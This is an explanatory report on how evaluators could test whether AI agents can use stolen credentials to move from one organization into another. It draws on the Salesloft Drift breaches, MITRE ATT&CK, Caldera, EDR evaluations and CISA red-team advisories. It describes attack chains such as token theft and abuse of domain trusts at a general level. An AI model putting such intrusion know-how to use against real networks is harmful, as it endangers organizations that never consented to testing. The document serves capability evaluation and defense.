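# Measuring whether AI agents can move between organizations using stolen credentials: what adversary emulation and red-team scoring can show

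## What it means to move between separate organizations with credentials

Lateral movement is when an intruder who has broken into one system goes on to others, often using passwords or keys picked up along the way. Security teams have prepared for it for years through adversary emulation, in which they reproduce the documented behavior of real attackers to test their defenses. They also authorize red teams to attack an organization and find out how far an intruder could get. Teams can describe both kinds of exercise using the terms in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker goals and techniques. Evaluators now use the same methods to measure AI agents, which are language models that can run software and take many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one.

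Cross-organization movement means using access gained in one organization to get into another that different people own, run and monitor. Human intruders have done this. The claim that an AI agent can do it is narrower than most claims that such measurements might support, and harder to test. Whether any published test shows it depends a good deal on what counts as "another organization" and on what the access consists of.

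### Credentials and the systems that check them

*NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement* (Grooten, 2018) reports on guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and compares the inside of many networks to an open-plan office. Firewalls and email filters protect the outer edge fairly well, but an attacker who gets past them often meets few further barriers.

A credential opens the doors that do exist. The word covers anything that proves identity to a system: a password, a cryptographic key, a certificate, an access token. An access token is a digital pass that lets software act for a user or a service. When an employee connects a scheduling app to a work calendar, the app need not keep the employee's password. It can keep an access token, which the calendar accepts each time the app presents it. OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing such passes. (Language models also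 read and write "tokens", small units of text by which evaluators measure the budget of a run. Those are text tokens and have nothing to do with access.)

Many access tokens work for whoever holds them. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) recommends tying each token to the software that first requested it, so that a stolen copy fails on the thief's machine. Without a restriction like this, a stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it.

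Okta is an identity provider, a service that checks who a user is and confirms it to other systems. Employees log in once, and the email and payroll systems accept that confirmation, so a breach at the provider can reach its customers. In October 2023 Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, traced an attack on its systems to Okta. Intruders had compromised an authentication token at Okta and used it to enter Cloudflare's Okta instance. Cloudflare's response team contained the attack and verified that it had affected no customer information.

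On Windows networks, Microsoft's Active Directory usually checks accounts and permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies describe it as the most widely used system of its kind in enterprise networks, and warn that an intruder who controls it has privileged access to every system and user it manages. A complete, self-contained instance of Active Directory is called a forest. According to Microsoft's *What Are Domains and Forests?*, a forest is a security boundary because by default it shares its information only internally.

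Administrators can link two forests with a trust, letting users in one reach resources in the other where permissions allow. According to Microsoft's *How trust relationships work for forests in Active Directory*, a trust between forests 1 and 2 and another between forests 2 and 3 do not create a trust between forests 1 and 3. Setting up a trust also requires cooperation, because the administrators of both forests must share a password for it or hold the necessary rights in both.

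One organization can have several forests, even though each forest resembles an organization in these ways. Microsoft's example of three linked forests is set within a single organization. Microsoft's *Specifying Security and Administrative Boundaries* recommends that a business unit that needs isolation deploy its own forest. An agent that crosses from one forest to another may therefore have only moved between departments, so the crossing alone should not be counted as a move between organizations.

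### Four properties of a separate organization

For the claim that AI agents can move between organizations, a second organization is separate from the first if it has its own administrators, identity system, monitoring, and authority to permit a test.

The second organization has its own administrators, who decide independently of the first who gets an account and which outside software may connect. It also has its own identity system, so an account from the first organization does not work there unless the second has agreed to accept it. Its logs and security analysts are separate too. This can help an intruder, because the second organization's defenders may not know that the first has been compromised, but it can also mean that an intruder who has learned to avoid one set of alarms has to start again with another.

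Authority to test a network is more a legal matter than a technical one. The managers of organization A can authorize a red team to enter A's network but not B's. A tester who finds a credential for B in A's files and tries it without B's consent is no longer conducting an authorized test.

These properties don't always occur together. A subsidiary might run its own forest and still send its logs to the parent company's security team. The same is true of simulations. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) includes a military intelligence scenario that models two critical infrastructure organizations, but one monitoring system covers the machines of both. An agent that moves from one to the other has crossed a boundary set by the scenario's designers. This is some evidence about its ability to find and use credentials, but the agent has not faced a second, independent set of defenders.

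### Chains and parallel campaigns

An attacker can compromise many organizations without moving between them. In a chain, the attacker uses access to organization A to enter organization B, and could not have entered B by that route without it. In a parallel campaign, the attacker compromises each organization separately, perhaps by the same method each time, and access to A plays no part in the entry into B. A count of victims does not distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires establishing whether the attacker would have got into B without first compromising A.

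Cloudflare's 2023 incident was a chain that began with Okta. A wave of break-ins at customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company, looks more like a parallel campaign. *Trust Center*, a page where the sales software company Salesloft posts security notices, attributes the Snowflake break-ins to credential stuffing against individual accounts protected only by passwords, with no breach of Snowflake's platform. The distinction is a little blurry because credential stuffing means trying passwords that leaked somewhere else, but trying old passwords from unknown sources is still very different from breaking into organization A and finding a way into organization B from there.

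### The Salesloft Drift compromise

The August 2025 chain of breaches that began with Salesloft shows fairly clearly what movement between organizations looks like, because several of the companies involved published their own accounts.

Salesloft owns Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of those companies keep their customer records with Salesforce, a cloud software firm that gives each customer company its own walled-off instance. Companies could let Drift work with those records by connecting the two products through OAuth access tokens, which Salesloft held. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an analysis by the security firm SpecterOps, argues that customers who switched Drift on "extended their trust boundary outward into Salesloft's cloud", and that most of them probably saw only an approved app.

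Salesloft reports that Mandiant, the incident response firm it hired, found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services, obtained the access tokens for customers' connections, and used them to reach customers' data. The intruder appears to have done no more than limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's main application. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, dates the theft from Salesforce instances to between August 8 and at least August 18. The group found no vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform behind the theft. Salesforce's systems accepted the stolen tokens because they were valid.

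Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially impacted organizations. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) speaks of hundreds, with the security company itself among them, and reports that the damage there stayed within its customer-records system. The "potentially" in Google's figure deserves some attention, because being a Drift customer did not settle a company's fate:

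- Okta found attempts to use a stolen access token against its Salesforce instance. They failed, because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses.
- Sophos (2025), another security company, used Drift without any direct connection to Salesforce, and judged its risk much lower for that reason.
- As Larsen and colleagues reported in an update, the intruder also held access tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to get at email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those access tokens could open only accounts that somebody had specifically linked to Drift, and no others at the same company.

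So the intruder's reach followed the connections that each customer had set up, and a customer's own controls could still close the door.

The organizations were separate for the purposes of this section, and the timeline in Cloudflare (2025) shows that their monitoring was separate too. The intruder entered Cloudflare's Salesforce instance on August 12 and copied the text of its support cases on August 17. Salesloft revoked the Drift connections on August 20, but Cloudflare had not yet been notified and had no indication that its own environment was involved until August 23. Its staff then reconstructed the intrusion from logs, although the intruder had tried to delete the evidence. The case does not fit the four properties perfectly, because Cloudflare administered the instance that the intruder entered, but Salesforce hosted it and could cut off Drift from its side. Cloudflare's own services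 and infrastructure stayed intact. Much of what companies now run is on someone else's servers, so a definition that required sole control of the hardware would exclude most of the interesting cases.

The Salesloft campaign was a short chain that branched to hundreds of customers in parallel. The step from Salesloft to each customer was a real crossing between organizations, since the access tokens came from Salesloft's environment. But the customer breaches did not depend on one another, so Cloudflare's loss did not depend on Palo Alto Networks'. The figure of 700 therefore counts the customers exposed through Salesloft, not successive moves from one company to the next.

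The intruder may well have wanted to extend the chain. Larsen and colleagues judge that the main aim was to harvest credentials. After copying the records, the intruder searched them for passwords and cloud access keys that might give access to the victims' other systems. Cloudflare searched the same stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which grant access to its programming interface. It replaced all of them and saw no sign of misuse. Cloudflare also recorded a failed attempt on August 9, three days before the main intrusion, to check whether a token issued to one of its customers was valid. It could not determine where that token came from but raised the possibility that the source was another Drift customer, in which case the attempt was aimed at extending the chain.

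A stronger candidate appeared that autumn. Gainsight, another software company whose product connects to Salesforce, had confirmed that it was a victim of the Drift campaign. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, intruders compromised Gainsight from late October 2025 and used its access tokens against Salesforce customers. Denis Calderone, a security executive quoted in Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025), said that the Salesloft breach exposed Gainsight, which in turn exposed more than 200 Salesforce customers. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* also traces the second breach to the first. That would make a chain with two crossings. The link is plausible, but Gainsight could have suffered two break-ins in three months without the first causing the second. *Cybersecurity Alert*, from FINRA, the self-regulator of US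 brokerages, makes the weaker claim that the two campaigns were similar.

How the intrusion began is also unclear. In September 2025 CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or from there into Drift's cloud environment. Salesloft later wrote, in its summary of the Mandiant investigation, that the intruder used GitHub access tokens and took secrets and code, but it did not explain how the tokens leaked. Google attributes the campaign to an actor it tracks as UNC6395. Evidence from incidents involving AI agents is separate.

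### Tests that stand in for real intrusions

Testing an agent on Salesloft's customers would be irresponsible, so evaluators use substitutes. The simplest is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained puzzle in which the agent must find and exploit a weakness to recover a hidden string, the flag. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a report on one of Anthropic's models, notes that even expert-level puzzles test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

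A cyber range, a simulated network in which an evaluator can run and score a whole attack, comes closer to that. Designers typically leave at least one route to the goal open on purpose (a planted path) and divide it into an ordered list of steps (a task chain), so that an agent that completes only some steps earns partial credit. The term "range" is used loosely. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) defines ranges as environments that emulate realistic organizational networks, yet one of its ten is a practice exercise built around a WordPress website. The AI Security Institute built a 32-step corporate network attack, and warns that its ranges lack active defenders and do not penalize an agent for actions that would set off alarms.

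What a score on any of these can show about cross-organization movement depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where traits like personality can't be observed directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI by having 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. The paper separates the phenomenon of interest from the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. In one well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A score can fail to support a claim about the phenomenon if the task represents the phenomenon poorly or the metric is a poor measure of performance on the task. Only 53.4% of the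 benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues also advise evaluators to identify the component abilities of a phenomenon and measure them separately. Moving between organizations requires several abilities. The agent has to gain access to the first organization, recognize that something it found there works at a second, use it to get in, and then operate in an unfamiliar environment against unfamiliar defenders. A test can give a high score for the first ability without measuring the others.

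The claim being tested is that an AI agent with access in one organization can use that access to enter a second one, which has its own administrators, identity system, monitoring and authority to permit a test. Direct evidence would be an entry into the second organization that depended on something the agent gained in the first. Breaking into both through the same unpatched flaw would not count as moving between them.

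## What adversary emulation frameworks record and what they were built to test

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, created ATT&CK to help defenders. In 2010 it set up a research project called FMX on part of its own corporate network, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to spot them. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the project measured success mainly by how well the defenders detected documented adversary behavior. Both teams needed a list of that behavior, and MITRE produced the first version in September 2013. The attacking team used the list to plan its scenarios, and the defending team used it to measure its progress. The list had 96 techniques when MITRE made it public in May 2015.

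So the defenders were being tested. The attackers' job was to reproduce behavior that somebody had already documented, and nobody graded their ingenuity. Evaluators who grade an AI attacker with the same catalogue are using it to test the other side, which may work, but they need to justify it.

### Tactics, techniques and reported examples

A tactic in ATT&CK is an intruder's short-term goal, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and many techniques divide into narrower sub-techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the tactic the "why" of an action and the technique the "how". Most goals have many techniques, and one technique can serve several goals. Under each technique, MITRE lists procedures, which are reported cases of a particular group, campaign or piece of malware using it.

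The current version of ATT&CK is v20, dated October 13, 2026 in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. The part that covers company networks and cloud services has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, with reported activity from 178 groups and 57 campaigns. In April, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026) for that month. An agent's count of tactics covered can therefore change between versions even if the agent stays the same.

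MITRE explains that its tactics are unordered and that a single intrusion may not include them all, although it lists them from reconnaissance to damage. An entry can include the permissions a technique requires, but a list of the techniques a group has used doesn't generally show which theft supplied the password for which login. That link is the most important information for studying movement between organizations.

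The examples come mainly from public reports, and Strom and colleagues acknowledge that victims never publicly report the vast majority of incidents. A technique with few examples might be rare, or companies might prefer not to disclose it. Breaches through a supplier seem likely to be underreported because of the legal risks involved.

### Entries that involve a second organization

MITRE defines the Lateral Movement tactic from the point of view of one victim, whose adversary "is trying to move through your environment". One of its techniques, Internal Spearphishing, explicitly concerns users within the same organization. Initial Access is the tactic of trying to get into "your network". Under ATT&CK, using a foothold in one company to enter another therefore counts as Initial Access against the second company. An evaluator who counts the Lateral Movement techniques in an agent's record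 is mostly counting moves inside a single network.

The entry that fits best, listed under Initial Access, is MITRE's *Trusted Relationship* (2018), which covers intruders who breach an organization that already has access to the intended victim, such as an IT contractor. Its examples come from 14 groups and one campaign, and several are clearly chains in the sense used here. APT28, a Russian group, broke into the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee's network and used that access to compromise the Democratic National Committee. POLONIUM used an IT company's credentials to target its customers, including a law firm and an aviation company. Sandworm Team, another Russian group, used dedicated network connections from one victim to enter a separate organization, so a crossing does not always depend on a stolen credential.

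These examples are good evidence that human intruders have moved between organizations many times. They are much less useful for measurement, because most are only a sentence or two long and rarely describe how the intruder recognized that the access would work elsewhere or how many attempts failed first.

In a supply chain compromise, an intruder tampers with a product before it reaches the customer, for instance by adding malicious code to a software update, and the customer then installs it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise*, which reproduces ATT&CK's text, includes "second-order" cases, in which an intruder uses access from one such compromise to tamper with another product and reach more victims. Such an attack crosses between organizations more than once. The text cites reporting on the attack on 3CX, a maker of business phone software. The Center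 also relates the technique to a "partner connection or credential" in VERIS, a separate vocabulary for describing incidents, so this entry is not clearly separate from Trusted Relationship.

The label Valid Accounts, which covers logging in with somebody's real credentials, is an even less clear sign that an attacker moved between organizations. In one example in MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017), the group menuPass used accounts that service providers shared with their clients to move between the two. Most of the other examples involve a single victim. The criminal group FIN6, for instance, moved around a victim's network using usernames and passwords from various systems on it. An agent that finds a password on one machine and uses it to log in to the machine next door would get the same label as menuPass. The list also includes two campaigns in which attackers used AI to exploit harvested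 credentials, but the label isn't enough to answer the questions they raise about real intrusions.

The remaining entry covers things that a system issues once a user has logged in or an account exists, including access tokens. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020) describes their abuse as a way to move "within an environment". But the narrower entry on access tokens, MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material*, last modified in November 2026, notes that a stolen token can be a first step toward compromising other services. For example, an intruder with access to a victim's main email account may be able to take over the victim's accounts elsewhere. Those services might belong to other companies, but the accounts still belong to the original victim, so taking them over hardly counts as entering a second organization.

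For example, an analyst could file the thefts from Salesloft's customers under Trusted Relationship, because the intruder came through a supplier, or under Application Access Token, because the intruder used stolen access tokens. Both labels would be right, but neither would show where the tokens came from.

### Caldera and the chaining of facts

Caldera, MITRE's open-source emulation software, can carry out attacks of the kind that ATT&CK catalogues. *CALDERA* (Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis, 2022) explains that many automated tools replay a fixed script, whereas Caldera can use information it gathers during the exercise. A central server sends instructions to small programs on the machines under test. MITRE calls these programs agents, but they only carry out instructions and are not AI agents. The person running the exercise chooses a set of available actions and a planner, the part of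 the software that selects what to do next.

Each action has requirements, which are facts that the system must know before the action can run. Each can also have a parser, which reads the output and adds any new facts to the store. Suppose an exercise starts with fact A, the goal is to obtain fact C, and three actions are available:

- Action 1 needs A and yields B.
- Action 2 needs B and yields C.
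- Action 3 needs A and yields D.

At the start, the system has only A, so only actions 1 and 3 can run. Action 2 also needs B, which action 1 produces. A planner that works backward from the goal finds that action 2 produces C and that action 1 must run first, so it runs those two and skips action 3. A simpler planner runs every action it can in a fixed order until none are left. It also reaches C, but it may run action 3 on the way, and on a real network each unnecessary action is another chance to set off an alarm.

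Earlier versions of Caldera had goal-oriented planning. Alford and colleagues report that MITRE's developers added actions faster than they could write the complete formal descriptions it requires. By 2022 the included planners either looped through the actions by priority or sorted them into stages. The developers concede that if a defender plants fake credentials, a simple planner may try them one after another until none are left, which they consider a poor imitation of a human intruder.

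Now suppose B is a credential from one company that opens a system at another. The planner's job doesn't change, because a person has already written down that action 1 can produce B and that action 2 accepts it. Making that connection may well be the hard part for an intruder on an unfamiliar network. A completed Caldera chain shows that the network allowed each step, but not that the attacker worked out what the credential was for. Researchers have since had AI agents choose the steps on platforms like this one, and what the results can show depends on how much of the matching the platform still does.

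A normal Caldera exercise tests the network. Alford and colleagues describe the purpose as an automated assessment of how susceptible a network is to a successful attack. A MITRE leaflet (2023) lists more uses, including evaluating security products, training analysts, and developing and testing offensive capabilities. Studying an attacker is therefore also a legitimate use of Caldera, but the evaluator has to separate what the attacker contributed from what the software did.

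### Tests that score the defender

Atomic Red Team is a library of small tests, each of which exercises one technique. The security company Red Canary introduced it in 2017 as a testing framework for defenders. Caldera came with nearly one thousand actions in 2022, many of them imported automatically from Atomic Red Team. A security team runs a test and checks whether its own tools recorded or blocked the activity. Because the tests score the defender and are not normally linked in a sequence, an AI agent that ran the whole library successfully would mainly show that it can follow instructions.

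Published emulation plans turn reports about a real group into a chain of steps for a red team to follow, so that defenders can see where they would have noticed the attack. Strom and colleagues define adversary emulation by this use of intelligence about specific adversaries, and its focus is whether an organization can detect or stop the activity at each point. They use "red teaming" to mean an exercise without known threat intelligence, in which the attackers try to reach an objective undetected. This distinction matters more for AI agents than for most security teams, because an agent given an emulation plan only has to execute someone else's chain, while an agent without the plan has to find its own way to the same objective.

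MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations use emulated attacks to test commercial security products, mostly endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on individual computers, looks for signs of intrusion and can block them. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) says the evaluations score each vendor's product on the quality of its detection and protection against an emulated group. Testing different products against the same emulated attack is a sensible way to compare them, but it can't rank attackers. Prinos and Brush add that the public results do not disclose which settings vendors changed to improve their scores, so a buyer who installs the same product may not get the same protection.

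Defenders face a chaining problem too. Prinos and Brush cite an analysis by Shen and colleagues of about 16,400 detection results from 37 vendors in these evaluations. Shen and colleagues concluded that alerts about single steps are too uncertain for a product to act on, and that it needs to link the steps to show the whole attack.

### Does covering many techniques show an ability to chain them?

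Even if an evaluator reports that an AI agent can perform 150 ATT&CK techniques, including several for stealing credentials and several for moving to other machines, it doesn't follow that the agent could steal a credential and use it to move. That is probably the most important inference that readers will be tempted to draw from the frameworks.

Suppose action 1 requires fact A and yields fact B, and action 2 requires B and yields fact C. One agent can perform twenty actions that need only A, but none of them yields B. Another can perform only actions 1 and 2. The first agent has ten times the coverage, but only the second can reach C. Even an agent that passes a separate test of every action might fail to reach C, because the test of action 2 has to supply B. In a real chain, the agent must notice B among everything else that action 1 turned up, remember it, and realize where it fits. When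 B is a credential for another company's system, there may be nothing nearby to indicate what it opens.

An agent that handles 150 techniques is presumably quite competent, and it would be odd if it could never combine two of them. The number of techniques an agent handles is therefore some evidence that it can carry out a whole chain. How closely the two abilities go together can only be learned by testing agents on whole chains, and an evaluator who has those results doesn't need the technique count very much.

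A low count isn't especially reassuring either. Several techniques can serve the same goal, so an intruder needs only one route that works. A low count would be reassuring only if the agent failed at every plausible way of getting into the second organization. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) also found patterns in real misuse that challenge the use of breadth as a measure of risk.

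Strom and colleagues warn that ATT&CK is not a checklist and that complete coverage is unrealistic, even for a single technique, because an attacker can carry out one technique in many ways and defenders cannot know them all in advance. They were writing for security teams and testers, but the warning also applies to AI agents, since one success shows only that the agent managed one version of a technique in one setting.

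Evidence from the defenders' side suggests that this is a practical problem. Prinos and Brush cite a 2024 study by Virkud and colleagues, which found that the detection rules of three products covered about 48% to 55% of ATT&CK techniques. Products that covered the same technique did not necessarily cover the same real attacks. Prinos and Brush also report a wide gap between what vendors claim and what researchers observe. When Karantzas and Patsakis tested eleven commercial EDR products against four attack scenarios, most of the products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks.

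Prinos and Brush then ran an experiment that shows how a technique label can mislead. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells an automated attack tool called NodeZero, and they ran the tool against an eight-machine laboratory protected by Microsoft Defender XDR. They tested defense agents built on two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller security model from Cisco. After each attack, the defense agent saw what had happened and chose which protective rules to switch on. The researchers analyzed 20 attack runs with about 2,388 recorded attacker events.

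Both defense agents usually switched on a rule against credential theft. Across the experiments it fired 55 times, while NodeZero made 370 attempts to steal credentials. The resulting ratio of 15% overstates the detection rate, because the rule fired predominantly on harmless Windows activity, and one ordinary system process caused 38 of the 55 events. A rule against running commands remotely fired 47 times, compared with 66 attacker actions, and often fired on processes that NodeZero had started. Microsoft reports such events only once an hour for each process, so the count may understate how much this rule caught.

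The rules that the defense agents chose also produced only 1.8% of blocks in the Claude trials and 0.7% in the Cisco trials. Nearly all of the blocks came from an autonomous layer in Microsoft's Defender XDR, which can restrict a user account without waiting for an operator. A researcher who didn't count the two separately could easily have credited the language models with blocks made by Defender XDR.

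The most worrying result for scoring attackers is that the defense behaved inconsistently. On May 18, with none of the rules enabled, the autonomous layer blocked 111 actions. Two days later, in the same laboratory with the same configuration, it blocked 991. Two attacking agents tested in the same week could have faced very different opposition, and the resulting gap in their scores would have looked like a difference in ability.

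The researchers also had to clear old alerts after each experiment. In early trials, the alerts accumulated until the autonomous layer blocked so much of NodeZero's credential theft and lateral movement that several runs produced almost no results. Clearing the alerts is a sensible way to make runs comparable. But it also gives the attacker an advantage it would not have in a real network, where alerts from its earlier activity would remain.

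The laboratory had two Active Directory forests with a trust between them. Prinos and Brush chose this layout partly to force NodeZero to steal credentials and cross from one forest to the other. The layout resembles separate organizations more closely than a flat network would, but the same security product protected both forests, and the researchers treat the laboratory as a controlled testbed rather than a full imitation of even one company.

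### The case for the frameworks

The frameworks are still useful. Before ATT&CK, defenders could choose between very general models of an attack and long lists of specific software flaws. Strom and colleagues designed ATT&CK to sit between the two, at a level where attackers and defenders can talk about the same action. MITRE (2026) calls it a common language, which seems right. If two laboratories both report that an agent used stolen access tokens, a reader can at least tell that they mean roughly the same thing. Without shared terms, each evaluator would invent its own names for the steps, and their results would be hard to compare.

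Emulation is also easier to repeat than a human exercise. Alford and colleagues describe live red-team engagements as costly, hard to commission, and inconsistent in scope and results. With Caldera, a team can run the same set of actions before and after a repair to see whether it helped. Prinos and Brush's experience with Defender XDR shows that repeating the attack does not guarantee repeating the test, but keeping the attack constant is still much better than controlling neither.

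MITRE bases ATT&CK mostly on reported incidents, so an evaluator who starts from it is less likely to spend months on a technique that no intruder would use. For movement between organizations, the examples under Trusted Relationship are the most valuable part, since they show that attackers do this and illustrate some of the forms it takes. But if an AI agent found a new way to move between companies, ATT&CK might have no suitable entry until somebody noticed and reported it.

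### How AI developers use them

The developers of the most capable AI models have adopted the frameworks mainly for threat modeling, working out in advance who might misuse a model and how. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that companies write down the steps an attacker must take, in order. It points to the Cyber Kill Chain, the defense company Lockheed Martin's model of the successive phases of an attack, and to ATT&CK for the tactics and techniques. It also mentions STRIDE, a scheme for sorting threats into types.

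This is a better use of ATT&CK than counting techniques. The Forum wants each scenario to specify the attacker, the weaknesses, the techniques, the stages and the likely damage. It then wants companies to look for bottlenecks, the steps that currently stop attackers and where help from an AI model would matter most. An agent that can perform forty easy techniques but fails at the one hard step looks much less dangerous under this approach than under a technique count. The Forum also advises companies to state their assumptions and update the scenarios as new incidents come in.

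The weak point is the connection between a scenario and a test score. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies consider mapping their threat models to evaluations, giving as an example SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in software. It is hard to see how a score on this benchmark would show whether an agent can recognize a credential for another company's system and use it, though skill at fixing bugs surely helps attackers in some ways. To its credit, the Forum thinks a single evaluation usually cannot settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and it recommends that companies weigh several kinds of evidence together.

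The Forum doesn't ask companies to include a second organization in their scenarios, though a company could choose to. Its guidance lists "moving laterally within a system" among the warning signs, as an example of gaining higher privileges. The guidance also sets out the cyber thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026. Meta's threshold, the automated compromise of a well-protected "corporate-scale environment", comes closest to describing the network under attack. That environment is one company's network, and none of the six companies sets a threshold for moving from one organization into another.

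## How human red teams test and report movement between organizations

Red-team assessments are closer to real intrusions than technique catalogues or scripted emulation, because skilled people choose their own way into a working organization while its staff defend it. They are also the obvious source of a human baseline, a record of how well people do at a task, for judging AI agents. Human red teams have moved between organizations, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published a detailed example. But red teams work mainly to help organizations fix their weaknesses, and their reports are much better suited to that than to comparing attackers.

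### How an assessment works

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms selected by regulators to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. In these tests, a red team targets the firm's live systems, copying the methods of attackers who might plausibly target the firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules.

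The firm first defines the scope, which is the business functions and computer systems the testers may attack. It also sets flags, which are objectives in real systems rather than hidden strings in a puzzle. The testers then write a plan stating which techniques they may use, how far they may go in deceiving employees, and what route they expect to take. The firm selects at least three scenarios, and the active attack must last at least 12 weeks.

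Only a small control team at the firm knows about the test, because defenders who expected an attack would probably be more alert than usual, and that would change the result.

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets them continue. For example, a team that has spent weeks failing to get past the email filters might receive a login to an employee's computer. Leg-ups make sensible use of expensive testers, but they allow a team to reach the last flag without completing every earlier step. The testers must list any leg-ups in their report, so readers of the full report can take them into account.

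CISA's assessments of critical infrastructure organizations follow a similar pattern. The organization requests the assessment, and a few "trusted agents" on its staff know about it and can choose targets. The red team tries to stay hidden in the first phase, then deliberately does things that should set off alarms in the second.

### SILENTSHIELD and the partner agencies

In July 2024 CISA (2024) described a different kind of assessment, called SILENTSHIELD, in advisory AA24-193A. The assessment targeted a large US federal civilian agency and took about eight months in 2023. For the first five months, the red team imitated a foreign government's hackers without warning the agency's defenders, and for the last three it worked with the defenders on improvements. From the start, one of the team's goals was to find routes from the agency into other networks.

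The team first broke into a group of servers running the Solaris operating system and took full control of them. It could not get from there into the agency's Windows network because it lacked credentials. It entered the Windows network separately, through a phishing email. There it found a file, left behind by a former employee, that contained passwords for powerful accounts. From there it eventually gained control of the agency's whole Windows domain, a set of accounts and machines under common administration.

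The agency's domain had trust relationships with several partner agencies. The team obtained a working account at one partner, but the account had too few permissions to access that partner's machines. That partner had a trust relationship with a second partner. The team used its credentials from the first partner to find a powerful account with a weak password at the second, then used that account to enter a machine there.

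Here a human red team moved between organizations more than once. Its way into the second partner depended on credentials from the first, which it could obtain only because of the original agency's connections. The team may have needed the first partner's account because a trust between two forests doesn't automatically extend to a third.

The case fits most of the definition of separate organizations. CISA describes the partners as external organizations, and each had its own domain controller, the server that checks logins on a Windows network. There is less evidence that they were monitored separately. CISA describes at length what the first agency's defenders missed, but its account of the crossing doesn't cover what the partners' defenders saw. This gap matters because an intruder who stays in a second organization for months has achieved much more than one its analysts remove the same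 afternoon.

It is also unclear how far the team got. In the narrative, it reaches a machine at the second partner, but the list of findings mentions a partner's domain controller, which would normally be a much more valuable target. The advisory labels the team's actions with ATT&CK techniques, but the passage on the partners has only one label, for looking up trust relationships, so a count of the labels would not show that the team had entered another agency.

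According to CISA, defenders did not detect the team during the first phase, although security software had quarantined several of its tools. The defenders did not always review the software's alerts, and system administrators spent weeks investigating odd network behavior without the agency's security operations center knowing. "Undetected" here seems to mean that nobody connected these signs and treated them as an intrusion. An evaluator scoring an AI agent on stealth would have to decide whether an alert that nobody reads counts as a detection.

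The team couldn't move from one part of the agency to another until it found Windows credentials some other way, but it got into a different agency through a trust relationship and a weak password. Moving between organizations is therefore not always harder than moving within one, and an agent that fails to cross an internal boundary may still cross an external one.

### What permission does to the evidence

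CISA writes that cross-organizational attack paths are "rarely identified or tested in regular assessments or audits". It attributes this to network ownership, legal agreements and the difficulty of seeing into suppliers' systems.

SILENTSHIELD could get around much of this because an unusual law lets CISA look for vulnerabilities in federal information systems with or without the agencies' authorization. The partners were also federal civilian agencies, and CISA does not report whether they had agreed to take part. Strictly, the agencies were not fully separate on the fourth property in the definition, the authority to permit a test, because CISA had legal power to test them all. That probably matters little for the technical question, since a stolen password works the same way regardless of who authorized the test.

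Private companies have no overseer equivalent to CISA. CISA can test a private company only on request, and the company's consent doesn't cover its customers or suppliers. The EU rules also forbid testers to include out-of-scope systems without authorization.

Most red-team reports don't show whether the team could have moved into another organization. If a hundred teams stayed inside the organization that hired them, we would learn almost nothing about whether they could have left.

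### Two assessments inside single organizations

The other two CISA assessments show how much test conditions can vary. Advisory AA23-059A (CISA, 2023) describes a three-month assessment in 2022 of a large critical infrastructure organization with sites across the United States. The red team sent phishing emails to seven employees and got access through two. It spread across several sites but reached neither of the two sensitive business systems it was targeting. A request for a second login factor stopped it at one, and it ran out of time before it could carry out a plausible plan for reaching the other.

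The team moved several times between distant sites separated by firewalls. All the sites belonged to the same organization, although on a network diagram these moves would look a lot like movement between organizations. The team also found credentials connected with the supplier of the organization's device-management software. When it tried to use them on the supplier's website, the site redirected it to the organization's own login page.

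The organization was not an easy target. The team searched more than three million internet addresses and found no easily exploitable service. It also obtained scrambled passwords for 610 service accounts but could not crack any of them.

The second assessment also lasted about three months. CISA (2024) announced it in November of that year, and CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (advisory AA24-326A) gives the details. Phishing failed this time, but the team got in through a web shell, a hidden page for controlling a server remotely, which was probably left over from someone else's earlier security testing. About two weeks later, the team controlled a Windows domain controller. It then reached some of the organization's sensitive systems but found no path to the network that held its industrial control devices.

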